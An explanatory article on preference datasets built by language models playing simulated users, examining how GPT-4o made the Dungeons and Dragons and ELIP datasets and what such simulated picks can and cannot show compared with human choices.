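# Preference datasets made by language models playing users, and what their choices can show

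## What a preference dataset is and why models now play the users

A preference dataset records choices between alternative responses to the same request. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to steer their models towards responses that people like. Researchers also use them to compare ways of doing this. People made the choices in the early datasets. In some recent ones, a language model writes the requests, the responses and descriptions of imaginary users, then plays each user in turn and picks the response that user would prefer.

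A simulated user is a language model instructed to answer or choose as a described person or character. The description is the profile, which much of the literature calls a persona. The candidates are the responses on offer, and the pick is the one recorded as preferred. The generator is the language model that produced any of this material.

### The preference record

A home baker asks a chatbot why their bread comes out dense, and the chatbot offers two candidate answers. One recommends a longer rise in two sentences, and the other is a page on gluten, water content and oven temperature. The baker picks the short one. The resulting record contains the question (the context), both candidates, labels marking which was chosen and which was rejected, and something that identifies the baker, perhaps an anonymous number with an age and a few lines about their tastes. "Chosen" means only that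 the baker picked that candidate over the other, and both could be wrong.

With many thousands of such records a developer can train a reward model. This is a model that takes in a request and a response and puts out a single number, higher for responses that people would tend to choose. Nobody supplies the numbers. Training pushes the chosen candidate's score above the rejected one's, using the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

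P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

Suppose the short answer scores 2 and the long one 1. The formula gives the short answer a 73% chance of winning. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the baker's choice, so it is 0.31 if the baker chose the short answer and 1.31 if the baker chose the long one. The larger penalty changes the scores more. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that the finished reward model scores highly.

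A developer can also skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the formula but defines a response's score s as a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the language model's probability of writing that response after training divided by its probability before. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still being updated, recommends methods of this family, with AI-made preferences, as the starting point for most practitioners. With more than two candidates, each one's chance of winning is its e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all of them. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) used that version for fantasy characters choosing among three actions.

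Standard preference tuning ignores who made each choice. If 60 bakers out of 100 choose the short answer and 40 choose the long one, the best-fitting gap in scores is log(60/40), about 0.4, and the tuned model will lean towards short answers for all 100. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes this as treating disagreement between users as noise when it is signal. Personalised methods learn something separate for each person, so they need records that link each choice to a user, and few such records exist.

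### Why choices from individual people are scarce

The obvious reason to have models play the users is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Personalisation makes the problem worse because it requires many records from each person. Thonet and colleagues consider it impractical to ask every user for a large set of annotations, and designed their method for questionnaires of fewer than 100 items.

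PRISM is the main public dataset that links choices to the people who made them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues presented it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In November and December 2023 they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave, then talked with some of 21 language models. A participant typed an opening message, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated each by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. Ratings convert easily into picks by taking the highest-rated response as the chosen one.

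PRISM is good evidence that a preference dataset should record who the user is. Among the American participants, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others. People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still disagreed about the responses.

PRISM also shows how little data a serious effort produces. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average. Pay alone came to roughly £16,000, and each person contributed about five conversations and 45 ratings. The sample leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with pseudonymous identifiers and checked for personal details, but they warn that privacy risks remain because people talked about sensitive matters. *EpiPersona* (2026) calls data of this kind "exceedingly difficult" to collect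 and counts PRISM among the few public sets with several records per person.

Preference datasets also become less useful as models change. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the candidate responses come from the model being trained or a close relative of it. Nobody can ask the same 1,500 people about every new model. When Kirk, Liu and colleagues went back to them two years later for the experiment in *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 took part.

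*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) disputes that scarcity is a serious obstacle. It answers the objection that comprehensive personal datasets are infeasible by arguing that they are also unnecessary, because some methods adapt to a user from a handful of examples. That may well be right about training, but it helps less with testing, because someone still has to find out whether the person likes the resulting responses.

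### From judging quality to playing a person

Language models first replaced people as judges of general quality. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, in which a language model read a written principle and two responses and chose the response that fitted the principle better. Their reward model learned from the language model's labels for harmlessness and people's labels for helpfulness, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) recounts. Other projects soon dropped the human labels, including AlpacaFarm (2023), which simulated human annotators. UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a strong model rated other models' responses, set a pattern that Lambert now finds in most popular DPO datasets. In all of these projects, the labelling model judged which response was better without reference to any particular reader.

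Asking a language model which response a particular person would prefer only requires changing its instructions. Personalized Soups, a 2023 dataset, varied its users by how expert, how detailed and how friendly a response they wanted. Ni, Wang and colleagues note in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (2026) that older user simulations were statistical models that first needed large amounts of data from real users. Language models don't need that data. Ni and colleagues sort simulations by how specific the simulated user is, from an average user, to a list of traits, to a named character, to an individual whose own chat logs and documents guide the model. Datasets without human choices don't reach that last level. Their profiles don't correspond to real people, so the model's choices can't be checked against those of the person it is playing.

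Research on personalisation now commonly uses simulated users. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 756 interaction histories that tests whether models can work out what a user wants in a particular setting. The generator, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 252 user profiles and gave each a set of people, places and tools with preferences attached. One user, a researcher, wants classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. The generator then played the user in conversation with an assistant, scoring each response from 1 to 10 and giving hints until a response earned a 10. A model under test reads eight past conversations and a new request, and has to infer the unstated preference. None of the ten models tested reached 50% precision or 65% recall, meaning that over half of what they inferred did not match the user's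 preference and over a third of what they should have inferred was missing.

Kim and colleagues used synthetic data rather than real users so that they could control how hard the task was, guarantee that every preference appeared somewhere in the conversations, and cover a wide variety of settings. They concede that this data "may not fully represent real user behavior and diversity". Two human annotators checked whether the preferences were visible in the simulated user's messages, and the team revised about 9% of the cases. The annotators also rated the requests 4.08 out of 5 for realism. These checks are useful for judging whether the preferences can be inferred from the conversations, but they don't test whether a real researcher in the simulated user's position would want what the profile says.

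In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with much longer histories. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 synthetic profiles and 1,300 preferences, all generated by a pipeline that runs on GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge that scores the open-ended answers. Models scored lower as the histories grew longer and the hints less direct. Guo and colleagues avoided predictable preferences, such as a dislike of fast food, because a model could guess those without reading the history. Kim and colleagues filtered theirs for the same reason. This is sensible test design, but it means that neither collection can show what people commonly like.

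### Three uses and the evidence each one needs

A dataset of simulated choices can be a benchmark, training material or evidence about people. Each use depends on a different claim, but they are easy to confuse because the same file can serve all three.

When used as a benchmark, the dataset has to support the claim that one learning method beats another. The simulated users' picks don't have to match any real person's choices, but they do have to pose a similar enough learning problem that the method that does best on simulated users also does best on real people. Researchers can check this by ranking the methods on both groups and comparing the results. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* cites some studies in which personalised methods win and others in which ordinary methods match or beat them, so the ranking may depend a good deal on whose preferences the test contains.

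A preference dataset used for training has to make the model more helpful to real users. The evidence for this comes from real users comparing the tuned model with an untuned one, preferably without knowing which is which. Tests with more simulated users of the kind that produced the training data can't establish whether real users benefit. Training might succeed even where the simulated users' choices represent no one's preferences well, if the model mostly learns from them to be clear and to answer the question.

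The claim that the picks show what people prefer needs the most evidence. Testing it means having people who fit the profiles choose among the same candidates, then comparing their choices with the simulator's one by one. Comparing only totals can mislead, because a simulator could reproduce the bakers' 60–40 split exactly while assigning the short answer to the wrong 60 bakers. Its picks would be fine for describing bakers in general but useless for serving any one of them.

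*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) builds on the premise that evidence supports a particular claim, and that stronger claims need more evidence. Evidence that justifies trusting a dataset as a benchmark does not by itself justify trusting it as a survey.

### Validity, noise and agreement

Validity is the degree to which a measurement supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides it into parts, of which content validity and criterion validity matter most here. Content validity is how well the situations and candidates cover what real users ask for and might want. Criterion validity is how well the results agree with an outside standard, in this case human choices. Reliability, a separate property, is the tendency of a measurement to give the same result when repeated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return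 the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure.

Two kinds of error correspond to these properties. Label noise is random error in the picks, so asking again could produce a different pick. Systematic error, or bias, pushes the picks in the same direction each time, so asking again does not reveal it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data is "low-noise and high-bias".

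Systematic errors are worse for a benchmark than random ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every record has two candidates and 10% of the picks are flipped at random. A method that predicts users' true preferences perfectly scores 90%. One that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, because it gains a little from flips that match its mistakes. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the better method stays ahead. Now suppose instead that the simulated user always picks the longer candidate, while people do so 80% of the time. A method that predicts people perfectly scores 80%, but a rule that always picks the longer candidate scores 100%. Rerunning the simulated user wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would make the same picks.

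Length preferences also distort simple agreement rates, which is why researchers often report Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how far two sets of choices agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Say a person and a simulated user both work through the same 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Simulated user picks longer | Simulated user picks shorter |
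|---|---|---|
| Person picks longer | 68 | 12 |
| Person picks shorter | 12 | 8 |

The two choosers agree on 76 of the 100 pairs. Each picked the longer candidate 80 times, and two independent choosers who did the same would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. If both had picked the longer candidate half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 76 matches would give a kappa of 0.52.

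People are inconsistent, so a kappa below 1 is not due only to the simulator's errors. A realistic ceiling is human self-consistency, which is how often people make the same choice when asked again or in a different way. If the person in the table repeated the task a month later and reached a kappa of only 0.3 with their own first answers, the simulated user's 0.25 would be rather good.

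## The Dungeons and Dragons dataset and how its choices were made

The DnD dataset is small enough to follow from start to finish, and OpenAI's GPT-4o made every part of it. It is named after Dungeons & Dragons, a tabletop game in which each player hears what their character is facing and decides what the character does next. Thonet and colleagues presented the dataset at a conference in November 2025, along with a companion dataset and FaST, their method for learning what a user likes from a short questionnaire.

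Thonet and colleagues designed much of the dataset around a questionnaire that gives every user the same questions with the same candidates, because a system can't tailor its questions to a new user it knows nothing about. In PRISM, each participant typed their own opening message, so the questions differ between users. An earlier dataset, PersonalLLM, does give its users the same questions, but those users are mathematical mixtures of reward models. DnD's users are characters with written descriptions, which let a reader check whether a pick makes sense in a way that PersonalLLM's mixtures don't.

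### From 200 situations to 1,290 picks

Thonet and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for 200 situations that a party of adventurers might meet on a quest and that call for a decision. They requested two batches of 100 within one conversation, hoping to keep the situations different from one another. The situations reflect the associations with quests that GPT-4o learned. Real players might argue at length over loot or a lie that one of them told, but if the model never produced such a scene, the dataset can't show how a character would handle it.

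Many of the situations overlapped anyway, so Thonet and colleagues then removed near-duplicates. They compared the situations using S-BERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Whenever two situations had a similarity above 0.7, they kept only one. They dropped over a third of the situations GPT-4o had written, leaving 129.

The filter is meant to make the test fair. A learning method is given some of a character's picks and has to predict the others, so if nearly the same scene appears in both sets, the method can do well by memorizing. But scenes with different text can still pose similar decisions. S-BERT might rate a troll guarding a bridge and a clerk guarding an archive as very different, even though both scenes offer the same choice between fighting, talking and sneaking past. Any such pairs would pass the filter and make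 the test easier than it looks.

GPT-4o then wrote three actions for each situation, all at once so that they would differ. It wrote them before the characters existed. That order suits a questionnaire meant for everyone, but it also means the procedure did not ensure that any of the three would fit a given character.

The fourth step was to create the ten characters. Each has a name, a race, a class (roughly a profession), a moral alignment (the game's label for how someone treats rules and other people), a background and a short description. Thonet and colleagues told GPT-4o to double-check that each description was compatible with the character's traits and to refine it if not. This makes the profiles coherent, which the next step needs, but it probably also makes them typical. An impulsive barbarian would pass the check easily, but GPT-4o might have rewritten the description of a cautious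 barbarian who hates violence. If characters are typical of their class, a method can guess a lot about them from the class alone.

One of the ten is Grog Strongjaw, a half-orc barbarian who shares his name with a barbarian in *Critical Role*, a popular web series in which voice actors play Dungeons & Dragons. GPT-4o seems to have taken the name from its training data, and when it played Grog, it may have used details from the series that are not in the profile.

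In the last step, GPT-4o played each of the ten characters in each of the 129 situations and picked its favourite of the three actions, giving 1,290 picks. These picks replace human choices, and errors in this step are the hardest to detect. GPT-4o may have misread the profile, picked what it would recommend to anyone, or favoured an action because of its place in the list (position bias). Some picks may also be label noise.

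Thonet and colleagues document this step less fully than the others. Their appendices print the prompts for scoring actions, writing new ones and judging them, but not the prompt for the picks. They don't report whether they shuffled the three actions, whether they asked more than once, or whether a person reviewed any of the picks. They knew that order matters, because they randomly swapped the two responses whenever a model compared a pair in their evaluation. They also mention "manual checks" when discussing their scoring method, but don't explain what the checks covered.

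The order of the actions could affect what the choices appear to show. FaST scores each action separately, without using its position, so a bias towards the first action would mostly look like noise, but it would look like a preference if the first action tended to be of a certain kind. In the one situation that the paper prints in full, the first action begins "I cautiously approach". If GPT-4o often wrote the careful option first and then tended to pick the first option, all ten characters would appear more careful than their profiles suggest.

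### Grog at the sorcerer's tower

In that situation, the party enters a lush valley with a stone tower in the middle. Smoke curls from the top window and the air smells of sulphur. Locals say a reclusive sorcerer lives there and guards ancient secrets. The three actions are to approach the tower carefully while looking for traps, to call out to the sorcerer and ask for a parley, and to explore the valley first for clues or a hidden path.

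Grog is massive, tattooed and "chaotic neutral". He loves battle and the wilderness, acts on impulse and often ignores rules. Such a character would presumably head straight for the tower. When GPT-4o was free to write his action, it had him do that, pound on the door and shout for the sorcerer to come out and face him.

None of the three candidates offers anything like that. The first takes him to the tower, but more cautiously than he would go. Another has him call out, which is loud enough for Grog, but he would be asking to talk. The other has him explore the valley, which fits his love of the wild, but the purpose is to gather information. Thonet and colleagues don't report which of the three GPT-4o picked for him. One could defend any of them, and the dataset records GPT-4o's choice as Grog's preference.

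The choice is forced, so the record is the same whether a character is delighted with an option or only putting up with it. Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that a user sometimes has to pick the "least worse" response.

Their scores give some idea of how often this happens. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, read a character's profile and an action and rated the fit from 0 to 5. A 2 means that any character could have done it, a 3 means that the action reflects some traits but overlooks important ones, and a 4 means that it fits most of them. GPT-4o's picks averaged 3.456 across the ten characters, but its picks for Grog averaged only 2.868. For comparison, a small language model that had no information about the characters wrote actions that averaged about 3.1. That average covers all ten characters rather than Grog alone, but it suggests that his profile did little to help GPT-4o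 when it had only these actions to choose from. Thonet and colleagues attribute Grog's low score to the socially careful behaviour typical of models like GPT-4o, which doesn't suit an aggressive barbarian.

Grog is an extreme case, but the other characters had to compromise too. When GPT-4o read the profile and wrote an action freely, the judge preferred that action to GPT-4o's own pick in 81.8% of comparisons on DnD. The freely written actions averaged about 3.93. The same model used the same profile both times, so the main difference was whether it could write its own action or had to pick one.

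The 81.8% probably overstates how badly the picks represent the characters. An action written for Grog can show his temper and strength, which a judge can check against his profile. The candidate actions had to suit all ten characters, so they could hardly include such specific details. Some picks may therefore have been the right decision, only described less specifically.

The picks are also more informative as a group than one at a time. FaST rates every action from 1 to 5 on twenty features, such as caution and physical exertion, and then learns a weight for each feature from one character's picks, without seeing the profile. An action's score is the sum of its ratings times the weights:

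score = w₁ × rating₁ + w₂ × rating₂ + … + w₂₀ × rating₂₀

From Grog's picks FaST learned a weight of 0.26 for direct action, 0.27 for physical exertion and −0.18 for caution. Take just these three features, with some invented ratings:

| Action | Direct action | Exertion | Caution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach carefully | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Call out for a parley | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
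| Charge the tower | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.47 |

The charge gets the highest score even though it was never one of Grog's options. FaST only needs Grog to have picked the more forceful action fairly consistently, even where none was forceful enough. Thonet and colleagues then used these scores to tune a small language model, which had Grog draw his sword and charge the entrance. The model's actions for Grog averaged 3.298, and the judge preferred them to his recorded picks 70.7% of the time. So a method can still learn a character's preferences from forced choices.

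The weights are less reliable as a description of the character. Grog's largest weight, 0.35, belongs to a feature called risk assessment, which Thonet and colleagues define as evaluating or mitigating danger. Read as a fact about Grog, this would mean that an impulsive barbarian cares most about managing danger, which would be odd. The small model that rated the features may have given high marks to anything risky, or the weight may compensate for those of overlapping features. Grog's more forceful options may also have included precautions because GPT-4o writes that way.

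### Eight users and four answers

The companion dataset, ELIP ("Explain Like I Prefer"), leaves less room for interpretation. Thonet and colleagues chose its 100 human-written questions by hand from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, looking for open-ended questions on varied topics. GPT-4o wrote four answers to each, varying the complexity, length and tone. The eight users cover every combination of three traits taken from Personalized Soups. Each user wants answers that are for a child or an expert, short or detailed, and funny or impersonal. GPT-4o then picked an answer for each user and question, for a total of 800 picks.

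Here the profile comes closer to determining the right pick. One answer to "What is civil engineering?" compares civil engineers to superheroes, which clearly suits a user who wants something funny for a child. Another mentions physics, mathematics and materials science in a formal tone, and better suits a user who wants something impersonal for an expert. A stranger could redo the picks by counting how many traits each answer satisfies, and would probably agree with GPT-4o on most of the clear cases.

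Some users still have to compromise on every question. An answer can't be both funny and impersonal, or both short and detailed, so it matches at most one user on all three traits. With only four answers per question, at least four of the eight users don't get everything they want. On civil engineering, for example, the user who wants a funny, detailed explanation for experts can't have one, because the funny answer is for children. The profile doesn't rank the traits, so GPT-4o had to decide whether this user cares more about the jokes or the expertise.

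GPT-4o's freely written answers beat its picks in 85.2% of comparisons on ELIP, slightly more often than on DnD. ELIP has the advantage that a reader can see which trait GPT-4o gave up in its pick, which is much harder with Grog.

### What would make Grog's pick correct

When a real person says they would rather have the short answer, that settles what they prefer, apart from slips and changes of mind. No real person is making Grog's choices, so those choices don't settle a preference in the same way.

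One option is to define the user as "GPT-4o playing Grog", so that whatever it picks is, by definition, what that user prefers. Only unstable picks then count as errors. This works for a benchmark that only tests whether a method can learn a pattern from a few dozen picks, but the picks then show only how GPT-4o plays a barbarian.

A more demanding answer is that the pick is correct if it follows from the profile, so that careful readers would make it too. One could test this by giving several people the profile and the situations, and checking whether they agree with each other before comparing their picks with GPT-4o's. I expect they would agree often on ELIP and much less at the sorcerer's tower.

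Adding a "none of these" option would also show how many of the choices are forced. Where careful readers disagree, the profile doesn't determine the choice, and the recorded pick is just how GPT-4o broke the tie. Thonet and colleagues don't report such a test.

A third possibility is to ask whoever has authority over the character, which is the player in a real game and the author in a novel. Novels already contain many of their authors' decisions.

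### Decisions that novelists made

In *Character is Destiny*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,462 such decisions from 388 novels into a dataset called LIFECHOICE. In their example from *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean, a former convict living as a respected mayor, learns that a court is about to condemn another man in his place. He could keep silent, help the man escape, look for a legal loophole, or go to court and reveal who he is, as he does in the novel.

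A language model also did much of the work of building LIFECHOICE. GPT-4 read character descriptions, chapter summaries and analyses by literary experts, looked for decisions that earlier chapters explain, and wrote three wrong options for each, which had to be plausible for an arbitrary person. Ten students then rated the questions, and Xu and colleagues dropped the low-rated ones. But the correct answer is the decision the novelist wrote, and it is always among the four options, so no character in LIFECHOICE ends up in Grog's position.

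The best result in 2024 was 67.95%, which GPT-4 reached when given a description of the character and relevant passages from earlier in the book. Guessing would give 25%. Three students who read the full text up to the decision got 92.01% right. When students had only the kind of profile that the model had, they got between 66.82% and 74.78%, depending on how Xu and colleagues had put it together. The human test covered only six novels, so the students' scores are rough, but the drop is large. It suggests that a profile leaves out a good part of what explains a character's decision.

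This is a discouraging result for simulating Grog, whose description is three sentences long, because the descriptions in LIFECHOICE ran to as many as 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. But a decision in a novel depends on a long plot, unlike a decision about a stranger's tower in a valley, so a short profile may be more useful in DnD. The ceiling for a simulator that works from a profile should be the accuracy of people who work from the same profile, and in this comparison those people were wrong at least a quarter of the time.

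Xu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was just remembering the books. They replaced names with placeholders and compared books by their number of online reviews. Accuracy was clearly higher for books with more than 5,000 reviews. Below that, it was about the same as for books published after GPT-4's training data ended, so they used 5,000 as the cut-off for the dataset. The wording of the options doesn't seem to have given the answers away either, since GPT-4 scored 26.08%, close to guessing, when it had only passages found by keyword search.

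An author's decision is an imperfect standard because, as Xu and colleagues point out, authors can write illogical choices. Sometimes a character goes down to the cellar for the sake of the plot.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, used LIFECHOICE as one of ten tests. GPT-5.4 scored 87%, and their own training raised a small open model from 67% to 80%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because the models received biographies averaging 26,000 characters and Sun and colleagues describe each option as coming with a motivation that explains it. Motivations can help a lot. In 2024, GPT-4 got nearly 97% right when Xu and colleagues told it the character's actual motivation. The size of the new test is also unclear, since the main text gives 100 questions per task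 and the appendix gives 600 for this one. With 100 questions, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

LIFECHOICE covers turning points in a character's life, while *ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary behaviour, including what characters say. It contains 17,560 four-way choices drawn from 143 literary works, with titles and names hidden. A model wrote the three alternatives to each real action, which had to make sense in the scene but be out of character, and then revised them to match the real action in length and form. Qwen-3-32B, an open model, chose the real action 78.30% of the time without special training. Gao, Ju and colleagues also trained models for the task. Training raised the best one's accuracy from 76.96% to 86.00%, and it did almost as well on 28 works left out of its training.

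One of their examples shows how a fixed profile can mislead. A cold, miserly employer who has resolved to change pretends to be stern when his clerk arrives late. An untrained model had him punish the clerk. In the book, recognisably *A Christmas Carol*, he raises the clerk's salary. DnD has no equivalent, because its situations are unconnected and Grog is the same in all 129 of them.

ACTOR's scores also need careful reading, because in every training pair the preferred action came from a book and the rejected one from a model. The trained models may have learned to spot model-written actions, a skill that would carry over to unseen books. Matching the length and form of the alternatives reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out. The trained models did get worse when Gao, Ju and colleagues removed the character profile, so they were using at least some of the information in it. A useful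 further test would be to show a model the four options without the scene or profile.

Other researchers avoid fixed options. *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing* (Peng and Shang, 2025) had models write the next action for 83 fictional characters in 5,141 scenes. A language model then compared each answer with what the character did in the story and scored it 100 if the two agreed, 50 if they were merely compatible and 0 if they conflicted. *BOOKMARKS* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison and included stories released after the tested model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. In a test like this, a model could answer that Grog charges the tower. However, the score then depends on whether another model treats two actions as equivalent.

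### Decisions that people made for simulated agents

The other outside standard is a person who chooses for the character. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected such choices in a simulated town, using a set-up similar to DnD's. GPT-4o wrote three candidates, and a person chose one of them for a character.

The characters are agents, meaning that a language model plans their actions, keeps a memory of what they have seen and speaks for them. Each of the 30 training scenarios is a social event, such as a coffee tasting, with four to eight agents who have their own goals and know only part of the situation. Eight software engineers each controlled two or three agents at a time over four weeks. Whenever one of their agents had to act, speak, plan or judge how important a memory was, the engineer saw the agent's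 goal, memories and surroundings, along with three candidate outputs in random order. The engineer could choose one or write a new one. This produced 57,239 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected output.

GPT-4o also ranked the same three candidates by its own preference. For actions, its first choice matched the human choice 39.6% of the time, where chance would give about 33%. The match was 35.3% for speech, 31.2% for plans and 29.3% for the importance of memories. It was highest, at 51.4%, for the questions agents ask themselves when reflecting on their experiences. For actions, kappa is only about 0.09 if chance agreement is taken as one third.

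That is a poor result for anyone hoping to replace the engineers with GPT-4o, especially since the engineers were judging competence, which people ought to agree on more than personal taste. Gao, Sheng and colleagues had asked them to consider, for example, whether an action was feasible, well timed and useful for the agent's goal. But only one person annotated each step, so nobody knows how often two engineers would have agreed. If the three candidates were often about equally good, two engineers might not have matched each other much more than 40% of the time either.

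There is some evidence that the human choices were better, not just different. Two other language models rated whole simulations on a five-point scale. When people guided the agents, the simulations scored 3.25 for how well the agents fulfilled their roles, compared with 2.81 when GPT-4o ran them by itself, and 3.09 for the quality of interactions, compared with 2.30. Since people mostly chose from options GPT-4o had written, it seems that GPT-4o could often produce a better option than the one it would have chosen.

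This shows that GPT-4o's choice among three of its own candidates can't be assumed to match a person's, even when the person has clear criteria and the same information. It doesn't directly measure the picks in DnD, because GPT-4o ranked the candidates by its own preference instead of playing a character with a strong personality, and the scenario was an invitation to a coffee tasting, not a sorcerer's tower.

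Unlike Grog, the engineers could also write their own answer. Choosing a candidate produces two pairs, one for each rejected candidate, and writing a new answer produces three. The 19,591 action pairs include 253 new actions, so they come from 9,669 decisions, and the engineers wrote their own action in about 2.6% of them. For speech, the rate was about 12%. Writing takes more effort than clicking, so they may have accepted some candidates they didn't much like. Still, these rates suggest that forced choices needn't be common when a model writes candidates for a particular character, using that character's goals and memories. DnD's candidates had to serve all ten characters, and GPT-4o wrote them before it had described any of the characters.

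## When the same model writes, chooses and judges

GPT-4o made the DnD dataset and also did much of the work in Thonet and colleagues' experiments with it, so a method that does well in those experiments may be good at learning what users like, or only good at matching GPT-4o. The table shows which model did each job, with ELIP for comparison.

| Job | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Situations or questions | GPT-4o | People |
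| Candidates | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Profiles | GPT-4o | Traits from Personalized Soups |
| Picks | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Naming the 20 features | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Rating candidates on the features | Phi-4-Mini or Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-Mini or Llama-3.2-3B |
| Model to be personalised | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Reference answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Final judging | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |

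The judge's name appears only in an appendix. GPT-4o-mini is a different model from GPT-4o, but both come from the same company and series. The small models that rate the features are from Microsoft (Phi) and Meta (Llama).

In half of the experiments, a method is given some of a character's picks and predicts the rest. Its score is how often its predictions match GPT-4o's picks, and the judge plays no part. In the other half, each method personalises the small Llama model, which then writes its own actions or answers, and GPT-4o-mini judges them.

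### How FaRM learns from picks

FaRM (Feature-aware Reward Model) is the part of FaST that learns from picks. GPT-4o names the 20 features after reading all the training situations and their candidates, but not the picks. A small model then gives the ratings, from 1 to 5. FaRM averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the small model gives each one, so a 40% chance of a 3 and a 60% chance of a 4 make 3.6.

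FaRM turns each candidate's score s, the weighted sum of its ratings, into a probability using the version of Bradley–Terry for several options, known as the McFadden choice model. Machine-learning researchers call the same function softmax:

P(pick candidate i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

Here are the three actions GPT-4o could pick for Grog at the sorcerer's tower, using three of his learned weights (0.26 for direct action, 0.27 for exertion and −0.18 for caution) and invented ratings:

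| Action | Direct action | Exertion | Caution | Score s | e^s | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach carefully | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.16 | 1.17 | 20% |
| Call out for a parley | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 2.59 | 43% |
| Explore the valley | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.79 | 2.20 | 37% |

Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Suppose GPT-4o picked the parley, which has a caution rating of 2. The average caution rating of the three actions, weighted by FaRM's probabilities in the table, is about 3. The pick was less cautious than that average, so this situation pushes the caution weight down. Training adjusts the other weights by the same method and repeats the process over all 64 training situations until the weights settle.

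Thonet and colleagues prove that the problem is convex, so training can't get stuck on weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Learning the weights for all eight ELIP users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while training standard reward models for the same users took about 50 minutes on a powerful graphics chip.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged, so FaRM can't distinguish a character who likes all of the options from one who likes none of them.

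### What the accuracy figures establish

FaRM correctly predicted 69.4% of GPT-4o's picks on DnD, where guessing would give 33.3%, and 75.3% on ELIP, where guessing would give 25%. These are averages over five random splits, and each test used only situations or questions that FaRM had not trained on. With the guessing rate as chance agreement, kappa is 0.54 on DnD and 0.67 on ELIP.

The results show that GPT-4o's picks for a profile follow a pattern that a method can learn from a few dozen examples. Random picks would have been impossible to predict, so label noise can't account for most of them. But a method can learn consistent mistakes as easily as correct picks, so its accuracy doesn't show whether GPT-4o understood the characters.

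Some of the regularity may come from GPT-4o rather than from the characters. If GPT-4o tended to choose the sensible option for everyone, FaRM could learn much the same weights for all ten characters and still do far better than guessing. One could check this by predicting each character's picks with weights learned from the other nine. The amount by which 69.4% exceeded that result would show how much FaRM had learned about the individual character. This is less of a concern for ELIP, because on each trait half of its users want the opposite of what the other half want.

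The comparison with other methods is less clear-cut than the headline figures. The table gives accuracy on the test questions, in per cent:

| Method | DnD with Phi | DnD with Llama | ELIP with Phi | ELIP with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaRM | 69.4 | 63.9 | 75.3 | 71.0 |
| Compositional Preference Model | 66.5 | 58.5 | 72.8 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary reward model | 63.9 | 62.6 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| Showing a model all the training picks | 45.5 | 40.9 | 30.0 | 26.8 |

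The Compositional Preference Model, an earlier method that Thonet and colleagues ran on FaRM's features, comes second with Phi and third with Llama. FaRM stays first, but with Llama its lead over the ordinary reward model shrinks to 1.3 points on DnD and 0.1 on ELIP. Changing the small supporting model therefore swaps the methods in second and third place, even though the picks stay the same.

### How a score can come to measure GPT-4o

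A labeller and a judge with the same preferences tend to confirm each other. Suppose GPT-4o associates barbarians with charging and shouting. It will pick options in which Grog does both, and GPT-4o-mini, which probably learned a similar association, will judge that those choices fit his profile. No human players take part, so the process would miss the objection of a player who had imagined Grog as a secretly frightened bully.

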